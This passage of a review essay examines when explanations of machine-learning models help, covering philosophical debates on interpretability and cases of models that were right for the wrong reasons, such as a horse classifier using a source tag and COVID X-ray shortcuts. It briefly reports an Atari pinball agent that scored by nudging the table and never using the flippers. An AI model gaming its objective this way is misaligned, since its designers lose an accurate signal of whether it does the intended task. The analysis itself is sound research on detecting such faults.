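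In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions the demand for explanations. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as a justified or non-discriminatory decision. They can often pursue that goal directly, for instance by comparing a model's error rates between groups. Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. Pedeferri's (2021) summary quotes the paper's comparison with a person who, when asked for the reason behind an answer, describes their neurons firing. A heatmap might likewise show how an output was produced without giving a reason to believe it.

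That objection works against using a heatmap to justify a decision, but it has less force against using one to check a decision, because the checker already knows the right basis and only needs to find out what the model used. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, think it is too quick to conclude that people should pursue such goals without reference to interpretability. They suggest that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, as money is in daily life. A developer who knows a model's decision basis can use that knowledge to look for discrimination, judge whether the model will work in another hospital, and notice a problem that nobody had thought to test for. Krishnan does not claim to have a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

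### Test data that share the flaw

Lapuschkin and colleagues reply that the same flaw can produce good results in both training and testing. One of their classifiers recognised horses by a source tag, while another used the horse and rider. Both had excellent scores on the collection of photographs.

This reply defeats the argument from held-out accuracy, but a randomised drug trial provides a different kind of evidence. Researchers randomly choose which patients get the drug, so they can attribute a clear difference in outcomes to it. A randomised trial of a classifier would likewise show whether patients do better when their doctors use the model, whatever the model bases its decisions on.

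The comparison with drugs is less convincing after the trial ends. Aspirin works through human biology, which varies little between hospitals or from year to year, whereas a classifier may depend on something a technician can easily change, such as a scanner setting. A hospital that doesn't know what the classifier bases its decisions on can't tell which changes require a new trial. Auditing would eventually reveal a failure, but only after some wrong decisions.

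Defenders of validation point out that the pneumonia model's low-risk rating for patients with asthma was correct as a prediction of who would die under existing care. The error would lie in using the rating to decide whom to admit, a task for which nobody had validated it. They are right, and a trial of admissions based on the model would probably have exposed the problem. But such a trial might have sent home patients who needed intensive care, whereas people could find the problem without endangering anyone by inspecting what the model based its predictions on.

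### Models that are interpretable from the start

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues for using models that people can read instead of relying on tests or later explanations of black boxes. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. If a readable model is just as accurate, a bank or court has no good reason to use a black box and then argue about whether its explanations are faithful.

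Rudin told Scallan in August 2026 that this view grew out of work on New York's power grid with the utility Con Edison. The data included barely intelligible trouble tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. A black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. Rudin then switched to very simple models, which the utility's engineers could read. The engineers helped find faults in both the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above the black box's. This is one case, told by an advocate, but it shows how interpretability can improve accuracy. The engineers knew things about the grid that were not in the data, but could contribute them only once they saw what the model was doing.

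Rudin also argues more generally that noise makes it statistically harder to tell a simple model from a complex one, so the set of about equally good models grows and is likely to include simple ones. Rudin and collaborators have proved results of this kind under what Rudin describes as very general conditions. The argument applies to lending, criminal justice and much of healthcare, where the data predict outcomes only roughly.

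The usual reply is that readable models can match complex ones on tables of data but not on raw images, sound or text. Rudin's own claim is strongest for tables. A 2019 summary of the paper says complex models often have no advantage "particularly when the data is structured" and the features are naturally meaningful, as income and existing debt are. A single pixel, or one air-pressure value in a recording, means nothing by itself, so a readable model first needs something to turn the pixels into features such as a wheel or a beak. Neural networks are good at this because they learn features that nobody specified, which also makes them hard to read. The argument that noise puts simple models on a level with complex ones is also weaker here, because people can tell a horse from a car in almost any photograph, which leaves little uncertainty about the label. Rudin has not conceded these areas,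 and the lab's plans include cancer detection and interpretable AI-generated music.

A readable model can still rely on a spurious correlation. Lipton (2017) points out in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that linear models are no better than neural networks at separating essential correlations from spurious ones. If every cow in the training data stood on grass, a linear model with a feature for grass could give it a large weight. Anyone can see that weight directly, without relying on an explanation method to report it correctly, but they must still know that grass is the wrong basis for identifying cows.

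Explanations computed after training may still be useful where readable models are unavailable. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate ones can make doctors who work with AI more accurate. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, suggests that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it stops people from ensuring that a model works on new patients, or from combining its output well with a doctor's judgement. By that standard, Rudin's proposal seems right for credit and risk scores, where readable models are often just as accurate. For scans, the choice depends on how much accuracy a readable model would lose and on what doctors do with its output, since a slightly less accurate model that they use well may help patients more.

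### An unexpected decision basis

Learning from a model is harder to justify than using one. Suppose a classifier detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples, and its explanation highlights a feature that no expert has linked to the disease. Someone checking the model for soundness would treat this as a warning, while someone looking for new knowledge would treat it as a possible discovery. The feature might be an early sign of the disease, or it might reflect how one clinic stored its samples, and either would raise the test score.

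Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that connecting horses with source tags is completely valid within their flawed dataset. People reject the connection because they already know what a horse is, but nobody has equivalent knowledge in the blood-test case. Lapuschkin and colleagues also say that a model used in science should be biologically, chemically or physically plausible. But researchers who accept only models that decide on plausible grounds will discard the most surprising discoveries along with many artefacts.

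Bayes' rule gives a way to work out which evidence would help. Let D be the hypothesis that the feature is a genuine sign of disease, A the hypothesis that it is an artefact, and E some new evidence:

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(A\mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid A)}$$

Suppose that one surprising feature in ten is genuine, so the odds start at 1 to 9. High accuracy on held-out samples from the same clinics is equally likely whether the feature is genuine or an artefact, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however high the accuracy. Now suppose researchers try the feature at a hospital with different equipment and procedures, where a genuine sign would still work with probability 0.9 and an artefact with probability 0.2. If it works, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 and the odds improve to 1 to 2. Success at another, equally different hospital would raise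 them to 9 to 4. These numbers are invented, but in general a successful test helps only if an artefact would probably have failed it. If both hospitals stored their samples in the same way as the original clinics, their results would add very little.

Even then, the researchers would know only that the feature predicts the disease, not how it is involved. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that no improvement in the model or its explanation would fill this gap. A reliability test compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a faithfulness test compares the explanation with the model, but neither examines the underlying causes. For example, someone could predict storms well from a barometer's needle and describe the method perfectly, but pushing the needle down would not cause rain.

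Lapuschkin and colleagues' condition for learning from a model, that "we can trust the system", is therefore ambiguous. A good record in varied conditions can justify trust in a model's predictions, but not the belief that the basis for its decisions reflects how the disease works, which many claims of discovery require. Oh and Jin allow an explanation to suggest a hypothesis about how the disease might work. Even a hypothesis needs outside support, such as existing theory, similar findings in well-understood systems, or a feasible experiment, because neither the model nor its explanation can distinguish a cause from an artefact of the training data that helps prediction.

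### Link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, not opacity, is the main obstacle to learning about the world from a neural network.

A transparent model does not necessarily explain the real world. The economist Thomas Schelling represented two groups of residents with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. Any coin with more than 70 per cent of its neighbours of the other kind moved to the nearest empty square, and the board ended up segregated. Anyone can follow the rule, but at first the model showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation. It began to explain real cities many years later, when researchers found some evidence that such preferences influence where people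 move. Hidden steps can also be harmless. A program can calculate a factorial in at least two ways, and a climate scientist whose model includes this calculation does not need to know which way it uses.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network that identifies melanoma from photographs of skin has a strong link, because doctors already know a great deal about how cancerous moles look. It can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
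- A network called Deep Patient predicts many diseases from medical records, with a weaker link. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its makers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about a patient. The model may partly be tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
- A network trained on dating-site photographs could tell which of two men was gay in 91 per cent of pairs, and which of two women in 83 per cent, when it had five pictures of each person. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

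Since all three are equally opaque, opacity can't explain why people learn more from some than from others. That part of the argument succeeds, but the melanoma example has a gap. Doctors know that the look of a mole is a sign of cancer, but this network might use something else in the photograph, and somebody has to check. People found the problem with the dating-site network in the same way, by learning which features it tracked. Sullivan partly accepts this, and says that heatmaps can help to rule out a network that distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. An explanation is then one step in establishing a link, and the rest requires evidence about the world.

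This evidence is often missing because data drive machine-learning models, whereas theories or hypotheses drive more traditional ones, a contrast Sullivan draws in a later reply to critics, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*. A traditional modeller usually has some reason for including a variable before fitting the model. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine-learning models as phenomenological, meaning that they describe observed regularities without explaining what produces them. An accurate prediction from such a model is therefore not a claim about mechanism.

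### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Researchers may not need to establish the link before they learn something. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) relies on an old distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it, associated with the philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper. An idea can come from anywhere, even a dream, if the evidence for it is independent of its origin. So a neural network can suggest where to look without anyone having to vouch for its reasoning.

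One of Duede's examples is a network that forecasts where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that did not, the network gave the place with the aftershock the higher probability 85 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the best existing theory and 50 per cent for guessing. This suggested that the theory was missing something. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities, without examining its internal workings. They found three quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. None of the three was an input or output of the network. The researchers could then judge a revised theory by the normal standards of geophysics.

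Duede also describes a study in which mathematicians used a network to find a relationship between properties of knots. They computed scores to see which inputs mattered, but the proof of the resulting theorem does not refer to the network. Duede says the scores only saved computing time, because the team could have searched through combinations of inputs instead. This point is reasonable for a limited list of named quantities, but such a search would be hopeless for an image with thousands of pixels, and without an explanation there might be no hypothesis to test.

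In science, independent tests remove most of the tension between checking a model and learning from it. Researchers don't have to decide in advance whether an unexpected decision basis is sound, because they can test it, and an artefact takes up their time but doesn't become a false finding. Testing can be slow, though. A mathematician can look for counterexamples on a computer, while a proposed sign of disease may take years of work with patients to test. If nine in ten unexpected decision bases are artefacts, researchers need some way to choose which to test, and those who choose by plausibility will again neglect the most surprising.

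The distinction doesn't help when the model's output is the finding. AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has made predictions for more than 200 million of them, far more than laboratories could check one by one. Duede mentions protein folding as a case in which opacity prevents scientists from examining the reasons for a result. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an October entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Beisbart (2026) finds it fair to say that AlphaFold 2's record justifies believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. Beisbart seems right about this case, because the record includes many comparisons with experimental data. Justified belief in the predicted shapes is different from understanding why proteins fold as they do, and Beisbart treats justified belief and understanding as separate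 questions. Beisbart also writes that the epistemology of AI is not yet an established field.

### Mechanisms found inside a model

Relevance scores only rank inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computation inside a network, and knowing the mechanism might support stronger conclusions about the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the history of neuroscience to set out what researchers must establish before drawing such conclusions.

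A network's internal activity may contain information that the network never uses, so researchers should remove the information and see whether the output changes. If it does, the part they altered matters, but its role may still be unclear. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupted their singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the region soon recovered. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other circuits. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers disable a component. Hu and colleagues therefore want experiments that separate rival accounts of what a component does, then tests of how the components depend on one another, and finally a check on whether other networks trained on the task are organised the same way.

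A mechanism that passes all these tests is well established as a description of the network, but Hu and colleagues still consider it only a hypothesis about the world, because the network's computation may differ from the process that generated the data. They recommend testing it with new measurements or experiments that are independent of the interpretability work and, where possible, of the model itself. A detailed mechanism has the advantage of making more specific predictions than a highlighted feature, so experiments can refute it more easily.

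A hospital that must decide now whether to use the Alzheimer's classifier can't wait for such experiments. It can test the model on samples from clinics with different storage and equipment, and use it only where it has proved accurate. If the model passes, the hospital can reasonably rely on its predictions without believing that anyone has found a cause of the disease. Even if it fails, the unexpected feature may still deserve a laboratory test, because a real sign of the disease can be too weak or variable for diagnosis.

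## Case reports of models that were right for the wrong reasons

The Alzheimer's classifier is an invented example, but researchers have published many real cases of accurate models that relied on something irrelevant. A case is stronger evidence that explanations are useful if the explanation revealed a fault nobody suspected and the researchers then changed the input to check that the model depended on the irrelevant feature. The horse classifier of 2019 meets both conditions.

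### The horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark collection of photographs. The classifiers had to identify which of twenty kinds of object, such as boats, cars and horses, each photograph contained.

One model was an older design called a Fisher vector classifier. It measures the edges and textures in many small patches of a picture, summarises how they compare with 256 typical patterns, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, and then trained further on PASCAL VOC pictures.

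They scored both models by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the test pictures. For each horse picture, they calculated the share of horses among all the pictures down to and including it, then averaged these shares. If three horses ranked first, second and fourth, the shares would be 1, 1 and ¾, and their average about 92 per cent. Across all twenty classes, the network did much better than the Fisher vector classifier, with 72.12 per cent against 59.99. On horses the two were almost level, at 81.60 per cent for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier.

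In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly on a small source tag in the lower left corner. The researchers then searched the collection and found similar tags, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade, on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

Two tests confirmed the finding. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner vanished, while the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. Erasing the tag hardly changed the network's prediction. The researchers also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly classified the original picture as containing no horse, but it classified the altered one as containing a horse. These tests used example pictures, but the average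 heatmap over all the horse pictures also highlights the bottom edge and the left corner.

The tag can't account for most of the classifier's correct answers, since four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. Many of the untagged pictures come from riding competitions, and in those the classifier relied on the hurdles. This is less clearly wrong than relying on the tag, because horses also jump hurdles outside this collection, but a classifier that depends on hurdles will miss a horse in a field.

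### How the test set hid the fault

Suppose a test set contains 100 horse pictures, 20 of them with a tag, and 900 other pictures without tags. Classifier A recognises horses by their shape and finds 80 of them, 16 with tags and 64 without. Classifier B finds all 20 tagged horses from the tag alone, and 60 of the other 80 by other means. Both find 80 horses, so if they also mistake the same number of other pictures for horses, their test scores are identical.

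Erasing the tags lowers the number of horses B finds to 60, while A still finds 80. Pasting a tag onto each of the 900 other pictures makes B classify them all as horses. Scoring the untagged pictures separately would also hint at the problem, since B finds 75 per cent of those horses and A finds 80 per cent, but someone would first have to suspect that the tag mattered.

Lapuschkin and colleagues overstate their case when they take the long neglect of the tags as clear evidence that analysing a model from observations alone does not work. The tags were on a fifth of the horse pictures, so anyone who looked at twenty of them at random had a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one, but people had no reason to think the tags mattered until they saw the heatmap. The Fisher vector classifier also scored only 42 to 60 per cent on cats, dogs, cows and sheep, which made its 80 per cent on horses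 suspiciously good. A careful reader could have asked why, although the heatmap made the answer much quicker to find.

A repaired model can also score lower on a test set that shares the flaw. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained a deep network on five of the PASCAL VOC classes, and it too focused on the source tag. They then retrained it with a penalty for relying on the tag's location. The heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78 to 73 per cent. The drop may come from no longer using the tag as a cue, or partly from the penalty itself. The clean heatmaps are also weaker evidence than they look, because the training discouraged relevance in that corner. Erasing the tag and checking whether the model's answer changes would be a better test.

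### Boats, and why the two models differed

Heatmaps showed that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water in the lower part of the picture. Boats in front of the water even received negative relevance, because they hid some of it. The classifier scored 70.88 per cent on boats, against the network's 77.20. A picture of a shipwreck on land confirmed the fault. The classifier labelled it "aeroplane", with strong evidence against a boat, while the network still detected evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck.

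To compare all twenty classes, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the boxes that PASCAL VOC provides around each object. They divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the boxes by the average inside:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average positive relevance outside the boxes}}{\text{average positive relevance inside the boxes}}$$

If background pixels average 0.2 and object pixels 0.8, μ is 0.25. A high μ means the model relies heavily on the background. For most classes, μ was much higher for the Fisher vector classifier than for the network. The network's μ was relatively high for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together in cluttered rooms, so the network also used surroundings when they helped predict the class.

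The paper attributes the difference partly to the design of the Fisher vector classifier, which describes eight areas of each picture separately: the whole picture, three strips and four quarters. This usually improves accuracy, but it also lets the linear classifier put a large weight on whatever keeps appearing in one place, such as a tag in the bottom left quarter. The PASCAL VOC training set is also small and lacks variety. The network had already learned features for such animals from ImageNet, whose classes include "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), so it mostly had to match those features to new labels.

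This account is plausible but untested, because the two models differed in both design and training data. Training the same network on PASCAL VOC alone would have helped to separate the two causes. The network that Schramowski and colleagues trained did learn the tag, so a deep network's design alone does not prevent this.

### Two video games

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined networks that played Atari games, where performance is measured by score. In *Video Pinball*, the heatmaps of a well-trained network did not highlight the flippers, the levers players normally use to keep the ball in play. When the researchers watched these games, they saw that the network steered the ball entirely by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid the "tilt" penalty. It sent the ball through one scoring lane four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it to another lane and scored there indefinitely.

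The explanation led to the finding that the network never needed the flippers, but a count of button presses would also have shown this. Whether the strategy is a fault depends on the purpose, because pushing the table is a good way to score in the Atari game, but a real pinball machine would probably tilt after a few strong pushes.

The heatmaps for a network playing *Breakout* looked sensible. In this game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and experienced players dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball gets behind the wall and scores repeatedly. The researchers saved the network at 200 stages of training, repeated the training six times, and measured the relevance on each object relative to its size. Relevance rose first on the ball, then on the paddle, and after about 40 to 50 stages on the tunnel. Sensitivity analysis did not register the tunnel.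 The network's developers had already seen it dig tunnels, so the heatmaps confirmed a known strategy and showed when it emerged.

Even when fully trained, the network could get stuck after losing a ball late in the game, pushing the paddle against the edge of the screen without ever pressing the button for a new ball. Play resumed only because the software chose one action in ten at random. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network had seen too few such situations in training. Its heatmaps looked sensible in ordinary play, but that did not guarantee it could handle this situation.

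### Medical cases

In the pneumonia case, researchers found the dangerous pattern without explaining the model they were worried about. Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that researchers in the 1990s had trained several models on data from the same patients. One model, a set of readable rules, rated asthma as lowering the risk of death. The researchers feared that a more accurate neural network had learned the same pattern, and decided not to use it. Nobody tested the network's advice on patients. The case therefore supports using readable models but provides little evidence about heatmaps.

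In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues reported that networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays did well on images from the sources they were trained on and much worse on images from other hospitals. This drop was enough to show that the networks failed, and explanations then helped to show why. The explanations highlighted text markers and the edges of the images, and editing the markers changed the networks' outputs.

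Skin cancer detection has a similar problem, because doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before photographing it. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that learned to associate these markings with malignant moles and produced 40 per cent more false positives when they were present. Its evidence is a comparison between marked and unmarked skin. Someone has to suspect the markings to make this comparison, but doesn't need an explanation of the model.

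### Foundation models

Instead of training a classifier from scratch, many developers now add a small classifier on top of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. A spurious feature that the foundation model emphasises can then affect every classifier built on it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such features. A foundation model turns each picture x into a list of numbers Φ(x), and it treats two pictures as similar if multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the products gives a large total. A method called BiLRP explains this total by running layer-wise relevance propagation on each number in both lists:

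$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying each region's share in one picture by each region's share in the other. Suppose the first number is 3 for the first picture and 2 for the second, so it adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the similarity. If a text label accounts for 2 of the 3 in the first picture and all of the 2 in the second, the pair of labels receives 2 × 2 = 4 of those 6 points. The two pictures therefore count as similar mainly because both contain text.

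Their medical example used PubMedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images and their captions. To imitate the early pandemic, when COVID-19 pictures were scarce, they combined 535 X-rays from a mixed collection on the website GitHub with 2,597 older ones from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). None of the NIH patients had COVID-19, so a model could correctly answer "no" just by recognising an NIH picture. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP averaged 88.6 per cent accuracy across the two classes, but only 75.2 per cent on the GitHub pictures alone.

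The false alarms explain most of this gap. The test set had 70 negative pictures, 45 from the NIH and 25 from GitHub. The classifier got all the NIH pictures right but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the GitHub ones, a false alarm rate of 40 per cent. Over all 70 negatives the rate was only 14 per cent, so the easy NIH pictures made the classifier look much safer than it was.

BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 images as similar because of text printed on both. In the published account, the breakdown by source revealed the failure, and BiLRP then suggested a likely cause. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that BiLRP did not need to know where any image came from, so it could have revealed the problem without source records. That is an advantage, but they had built the dataset themselves and knew where problems were likely. Their main results also don't include a test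 with the printed text erased, which would have confirmed the cause more directly.

BiLRP indicated that CLIP, the general-purpose model behind PubMedCLIP, matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. Earlier researchers had already reported this shortcut in ordinary classifiers. When Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a logo into every truck picture, the accuracy of the classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent over eight kinds of truck. Classifiers built on two other foundation models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, lost at most 0.3 points. When the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, accuracy returned to 85.0 per cent with the logo and rose to 85.2 per cent on the original pictures. This is among the best-supported cases, because they changed both the pictures and the suspected part of the model.

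The evidence on fish is less direct. BiLRP showed that the models often relied on the people holding the fish rather than on the fish themselves. When the researchers kept only pictures with people in them and balanced the classes, BarlowTwins fell from 83.1 to 75.6 per cent and SimCLR from 82.2 to 78.6. Pictures with people may be harder to classify, since a conventionally trained classifier also fell, from 86.2 to 84.2, but the 7.5-point loss for BarlowTwins is probably too large for that to be the whole explanation.

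Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and printed words and faces often help with that. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise that two crops come from the same picture, and a person in the middle is enough for that. If this is right, collecting more pictures of the same kind won't solve the problem, and those who train the foundation model are best placed to fix it.

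### Industrial inspection

The same paper examined models that detect defects in factory products such as bottles, pills and toothbrushes. Defects are rare and varied, so developers usually train these models only on pictures of flawless products. One simple model, D2Neighbors, compares the pixels of a new picture with those of the flawless examples and gives it a high anomaly score if even the most similar examples differ greatly from it.

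D2Neighbors did surprisingly well, with an average F1 score of 0.92 across five kinds of product. A score of 1 would mean that it found every defect and raised no false alarms. An ordinary heatmap mostly highlighted the real defects, but also some of the background. The researchers then split each picture into coarse and fine patterns and assigned relevance to both. Much of the background relevance came from very fine detail unrelated to the defects.

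To test whether this mattered, they changed the software that shrinks the model's input pictures. The new software smooths the result, which improves the picture but removes fine detail. The F1 score of D2Neighbors fell to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. The score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated model, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the input pictures made both models robust, with scores of 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore under the new software.

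Here the explanation came before the test and correctly suggested what would break the model. The case resembles Clever Hans less closely than the horse pictures do, because fine detail did not stand in for a defect the way the tag stood in for a horse. Smoothing lowered all the anomaly scores, so a factory might recover some of the lost performance by choosing a new threshold. Kauffmann and colleagues also simulated the software change, so the case shows how an inspection system could fail, not that one had failed in a factory.

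### Laboratory instruments

Scientists often work with small datasets from a few instruments, which makes spurious correlations likely. Schramowski and colleagues trained a network to detect a fungal disease in samples of sugar beet leaf from hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. The network averaged 99 per cent accuracy over the two classes, but explanations of its decisions showed that it relied partly on the agar, the jelly on which the samples lay.

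They checked this by replacing the background. Accuracy fell to 81 per cent when they filled it with the average values of the areas outside the leaf, and to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when they used the average of the whole image. The size of the drop therefore depended heavily on the replacement, which is a weakness of all such tests. But a network they had retrained to ignore the background scored 87 and 82 per cent on the same altered images, so the unfamiliar backgrounds can't explain the whole drop. On the original images, the corrected network scored 95 per cent, and the flawed one again scored higher.

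A study from Case Western Reserve University, published in *Communications Materials* on 19 October, compared two networks pretrained on different data. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, the networks estimated the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffractograms, which record how a material scatters X-rays. One network was pretrained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and the other on both those photographs and simulated diffractograms. The researchers then trained both networks on only 250 real diffractograms.

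Both networks were highly accurate, but the first relied on background textures and pixel noise. The second used the Bragg reflections, the peaks produced by crystals, which a physicist would also examine. Radar Digital reports that attention maps and tests of robustness revealed the difference, but not which came first, so it isn't clear whether an explanation found the fault. The result qualifies the account of the horse pictures, where ImageNet probably helped because it contained horses and similar animals. ImageNet contains nothing like a diffractogram, so earlier training seems to protect a model only when it is relevant to the task.

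The other case from October concerns photoacoustic imaging, which uses light and ultrasound to show blood vessels. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study that used four devices and patients from two studies of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. Networks identified with 100 per cent accuracy which device had taken a picture, even among devices of the same model. The researchers then varied how closely the device was linked to the patient's health. When the two were correlated, networks trained to detect the disease used the device as a shortcut.

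This evidence came from controlled training rather than from an explanation. The researchers suspected the hardware and designed an experiment to test this. A heatmap might well have missed the fault, because it shows where a model finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. If a device leaves faint noise across the whole picture, including the blood vessels, a heatmap could highlight the vessels and look sound. The inspection models had a similar problem, and Kauffmann and colleagues had to separate fine detail from coarse before the cause became clear. The source tag was much easier to find because it sat in a corner, away from the horse.

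### How many faults went unnoticed

The cases show that explanations can reveal a fault nobody suspected, and the horse pictures are the clearest example, but the cases can't show how often this happens. Suppose researchers publish nine cases in which a heatmap exposed a fault. Those reports would be identical whether the models they examined had ten faults in total, of which heatmaps exposed 90 per cent, or thirty, of which heatmaps exposed 30 per cent.

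The people who found the source tag missed at least one other fault. They had inspected heatmaps for all twenty PASCAL VOC classes without noticing that their neural network, the one of their two models that seemed sound, partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the pictures. Only an automated analysis later revealed this. They were experts in the method and were looking for exactly this kind of problem, so a doctor or engineer with less time would presumably miss more.

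Researchers rarely publish false alarms either, so readers can't tell from the cases how much work goes into each real discovery. Researchers also don't usually compare explanations with easier checks, such as the breakdown by source that exposed the COVID-19 classifier's flaw, or the comparison of marked and unmarked skin that measured the effect of the doctors' markings.

Some checks don't need a trained model. The Jerusalem Post reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have developed G-AUDIT, which looks for attributes of a dataset that a model could exploit. In one set of medical images, it rated image height, image width and year of collection as the greatest risks. Such a tool might have detected the difference between the two X-ray collections. It would have detected the source tag only if somebody had recorded which pictures had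 one, whereas the heatmap highlighted the tag without such a record. Only tests on models with known faults can measure how useful that advantage is.

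## Experiments with flaws planted on purpose

To test explanations on models with known flaws, researchers plant the flaws themselves. They add a spurious correlation to the training data, for example by pasting a hospital tag onto every X-ray in one class, and train a model on the altered data. They check that the model relies on the tag, then test whether explanations reveal this. They also need sound models for comparison, because a method that flagged every model would catch every flaw without being able to tell flawed models from sound ones.

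The check is necessary because a model may ignore a planted correlation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance with a "spurious score". For a signal s planted in class j, the score is the probability that adding the signal moves an input into that class when the model had previously put it in another:

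$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x + s) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

A model counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class tested.

Suppose checkers examine 50 flawed and 50 sound models, and reject 40 of the flawed ones and 10 of the sound ones. Their miss rate and false-alarm rate are both 20 per cent. Case reports provide neither figure. Together with the share of models that are flawed, these rates determine how often a rejection is right. If only one model in ten were flawed, the same checkers would reject 8 flawed models and 18 sound ones out of every hundred, so fewer than a third of their rejections would be right. Most of the experiments don't provide these rates, because they measure how similar heatmaps look instead of counting checkers' decisions.

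### Scrambling the network

In an early test, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) replaced all of a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the heatmaps as they went. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned.

Heatmaps made from plain gradients changed when layers were randomised, but those from Guided Backpropagation barely changed, however many layers were random. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative values as it works backward through the network. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without a trained model. Someone who saw a neatly outlined bird might conclude that the network recognised it by its shape, even though the outline came from the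 photograph.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of them. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

With two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird remained recognisable in the heatmaps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once. A numerical comparison of the signed scores would reveal the damage, but a person looking at the picture might miss it. This matters for LRP because its ε variant gives the same scores as gradient times input in a common type of network, provided the network has no bias terms.

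*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the pictures. If a photograph contains only one object, heatmaps from trained and random networks may both highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to name one or the other. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its heatmaps looked different from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to random weights. These results make the 2018 verdict on Guided Backpropagation less general, but passing such a test is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still fail to reveal a particular flaw.

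### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

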